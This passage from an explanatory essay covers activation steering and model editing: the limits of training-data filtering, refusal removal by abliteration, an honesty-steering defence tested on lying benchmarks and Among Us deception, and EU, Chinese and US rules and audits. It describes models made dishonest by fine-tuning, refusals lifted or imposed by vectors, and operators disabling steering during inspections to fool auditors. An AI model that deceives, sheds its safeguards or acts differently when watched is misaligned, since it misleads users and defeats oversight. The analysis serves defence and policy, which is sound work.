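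Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find information that was filtered out of its training data. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, stopped the models from using the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Results also depend on how developers filter, and Casper and colleagues cite an unsuccessful attempt with gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both need much of the same knowledge.

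### Why filtering doesn't prevent slant

Filtering works for facts because a precise technical fact appears in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with propensities, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes less resistant to jailbreaks after safety training. One explanation is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

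Political slant probably belongs with the propensities, although none of these researchers tested it. A model can praise or attack a government using words and arguments from millions of ordinary documents. To prevent anyone from steering it left or right, a developer would have to remove so much news, history and debate from its training data that the model could hardly discuss politics.

Filtering training data could instead create a slant. If a developer removed every account of a massacre, the model would have no information about it, and no steering vector could recover the facts. But García-Ferrero and colleagues think it is extremely hard to remove a subject or viewpoint completely from such large datasets. Even the Qwen model whose political refusals they lifted contained a good deal of information about those subjects, including different points of view.

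### Steering as a defence against dishonesty

An operator can also use steering to protect a model while it runs. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code. In one version, the system prompt told it to admit the mistake, and in the other to deflect questions about it. Steering every token equally made the text repetitive, so they corrected only the activations that looked dishonest:

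h′ = h + (s − v·h)v if v·h < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Here v is the honesty direction scaled to length 1, m is the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and s is a target well inside the honest range. If m is 2 and s is 5, an activation with a component of 1 along v moves to 5, and one with a component of 3 does not change.

Using a vector to steer Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty raised its score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2%. When models played Among Us, a game in which two impostors try to deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. The vector from the original Llama also raised the MASK score of a copy made less honest by fine-tuning on risky financial advice, from 46.2% to 79.4%.

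The main drawback was that Llama lost general ability. Many activations on ordinary questions fell near or below the boundary, so the software corrected text that had nothing wrong with it. A gentler version, which moves each activation across the boundary in proportion to how far it was on the wrong side, kept more of the model's ability but scored only 75.5% on MASK. The benchmarks for lost ability did not cover refusals, and Korznikov's group found that even random steering can weaken refusals.

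This defence helps protect an operator from malicious prompts or a tampered model, but it doesn't protect users from the operator, who can switch it off or reverse its sign. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

### Should researchers publish these methods?

Almost everything known about misusing steering comes from published research, and many of the researchers have considered the risk of publishing it. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering, calls steering dual-use and includes diagnostic code but no model weights.

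García-Ferrero and colleagues defend publication by arguing that ways of removing safety training were already in the literature and that people could already download models without it. This is a good response to concerns about criminals, since one more paper adds little to what Heretic does automatically. It is less convincing about censors. In their ethics statement, the researchers discuss lifting political refusals and the possible loss of safety training, but not the use of the same vector to impose political refusals, even though they did this in their own experiment. Targeting political questions while leaving other answers mostly unchanged was also closer to a new ability than removing refusals was.

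The argument that a method is already public has another limit, because each author can point to the publication before theirs. The 2024 experiments, Labonne's guide and Heretic all relied on roughly the same idea, yet each made it available to people with less skill. How much easier a new publication makes a method to use matters more than whether the method is already public.

Publication also helps defenders. Brugere and colleagues recognised that naming weak defences could help an attacker choose a target, but decided that silence would leave developers trusting those defences. They released no attacked or defended models. Young released most of the edited models from the 2026 comparison but withheld five versions of Gemma 2 27B. A sensible rule is to publish equations and test results, which let other people check a claim and build defences, but to withhold finished models without refusals,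 which mostly save work for people who want to use them.

### The European Union: a ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act restricts the steering of viewpoints only in extreme cases. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

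A hidden steering vector could count as a deceptive technique, but the ban's other conditions are harder to meet. A regulator would have to prove that the vector changed people's behaviour and that this caused harm. In the experiment on basic income, eight weeks of hidden argument had no measurable effect on opinion. The ban would more plausibly apply to an operator who steered a companion chatbot to be warm and then used people's attachment to take their money. An answer that only favours one party's account of history would probably be legal.

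The Act places separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, including documentation and a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² operations (a third of 10²³) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a hundred times that for a model that poses a systemic risk.

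Abliteration falls well below this. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, an unusually large job, took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time. If each processor performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the maximum for Nvidia's widely used H100, the total would be

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹

That is about a quarter of the lowest possible limit, and the limit based on GLM-5.3's own training would almost certainly be much higher. The amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much someone has changed a model's behaviour, even if it is a reasonable measure of how much they have taught it. As the guidelines stand, a person can remove a model's refusals or write a political slant into its weights without becoming its provider. The Commission presents the test as indicative, however, so it could still decide that a small edit matters.

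The computing test doesn't apply to Article 5, which covers anyone who markets or uses a banned system, even one built on open-source software. The gap therefore applies more to people who edit and upload models than to companies that run them as products.

### China: an obligation to control viewpoints

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it and correct the model, for example by further training. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment.

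The Measures regulate results but not methods, so a company could comply through training, filters, a system prompt or steering. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, describes how to test the results. Under this document, a company should keep at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse and at least 500 that it ought to answer. When tested on a sample of each set, the model should refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second.

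The tests include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes that a model should answer, so a model that refused everything sensitive would fail. The safest way to pass is to give an approved answer. This may be one reason why newer Qwen models refuse less and slant their answers more, although nobody has shown that the tests caused the change.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't stop a foreigner from downloading a Chinese model and steering it to discuss Tiananmen. But they affect foreign users indirectly, because a developer that trains one model for both China and abroad builds the required answers into weights that anyone can download. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, but these show only that a machine wrote the text, not whether it follows an official line.

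### The United States: neutrality for federal buyers

The US government restricts slanted models only when it is the customer. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

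Secretly steering a model towards a party's views would break this rule, but an agency might not find out. Under the order, companies can show that they comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents, and officials must avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A system prompt would not reveal a steering vector, but test results might if the agency chose the questions.

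The order could also encourage steering. The models that Kim's group tested wrote mildly liberal essays without intervention, so a company that wanted a federal contract might steer its model towards the centre. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its idea of neutrality is politically disputed.

American companies have also made voluntary commitments, starting with a set that seven of them agreed with the White House in July 2023. They promised to test powerful new models before release and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Meta, which publishes open weights, was one of the seven, so the promise to test could cover open-weight models. It didn't cover changes other people made after release, and none of the commitments prohibited slanted answers. Any later pledge also applies only to the companies that make it. The people who upload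 edited models haven't signed one, and Chinese developers such as Z.ai weren't among the seven.

### Disclosure, labels and outside audits

None of these rules clearly requires an operator to tell ordinary users that it is steering a model, but a new disclosure rule could. Anthropic's reversal over Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards suggests that disclosure can change what a company does even without a regulator.

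Operators can fairly object that a detailed description of a safeguard helps people get round it. To avoid this, they could disclose the subject and purpose of an intervention but keep the vector and its settings private. Deciding what operators should have to disclose is harder. A rule about activation steering alone would miss system prompts and the trained-in slant that researchers have actually measured, and companies could avoid it by changing technique. A better rule would require operators to say which subjects their models avoid and which positions the models favour, whatever technique produces this behaviour, although an operator with something to hide could still lie.

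Labels would suit open-weight models, which often have no single operator. A hosting site could require each uploader to name the original model, describe the edit and report how the model's refusals changed. Businesses that build on someone else's model would benefit most, because they may not realise the model has lost its safeguards. Labels would also help researchers track how edited models spread, a task Casper and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems.

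A compulsory label could work as an advertisement, because "uncensored" is already a selling point. Uploaders could also leave out whatever they wanted to hide. The site could check some claims by comparing the model's weights with the original's, but Hurtado's audit gives false alarms and has not been tested on edits that add a political slant. A site would do less harm by questioning the uploader about a flagged model than by deleting it automatically.

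Of these proposals, only an outside audit doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever made the change. An auditor with access to the running system could look for steering directly, ask matched questions about different countries and parties, and compare the answers with those of an unsteered copy. Small operators may not be able to afford this, and it exposes trade secrets. A dishonest operator could also turn conditional steering off during the inspection, so the auditor would need to check repeatedly through ordinary customer accounts.

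Audits can also be used to enforce a slant rather than expose one, depending on who sets the questions. China's tests, for example, check whether a model gives politically acceptable answers. If auditors publish the questions, the answers and the standard for judging them, other people can at least see whether an audit is being used to expose a slant or enforce one.
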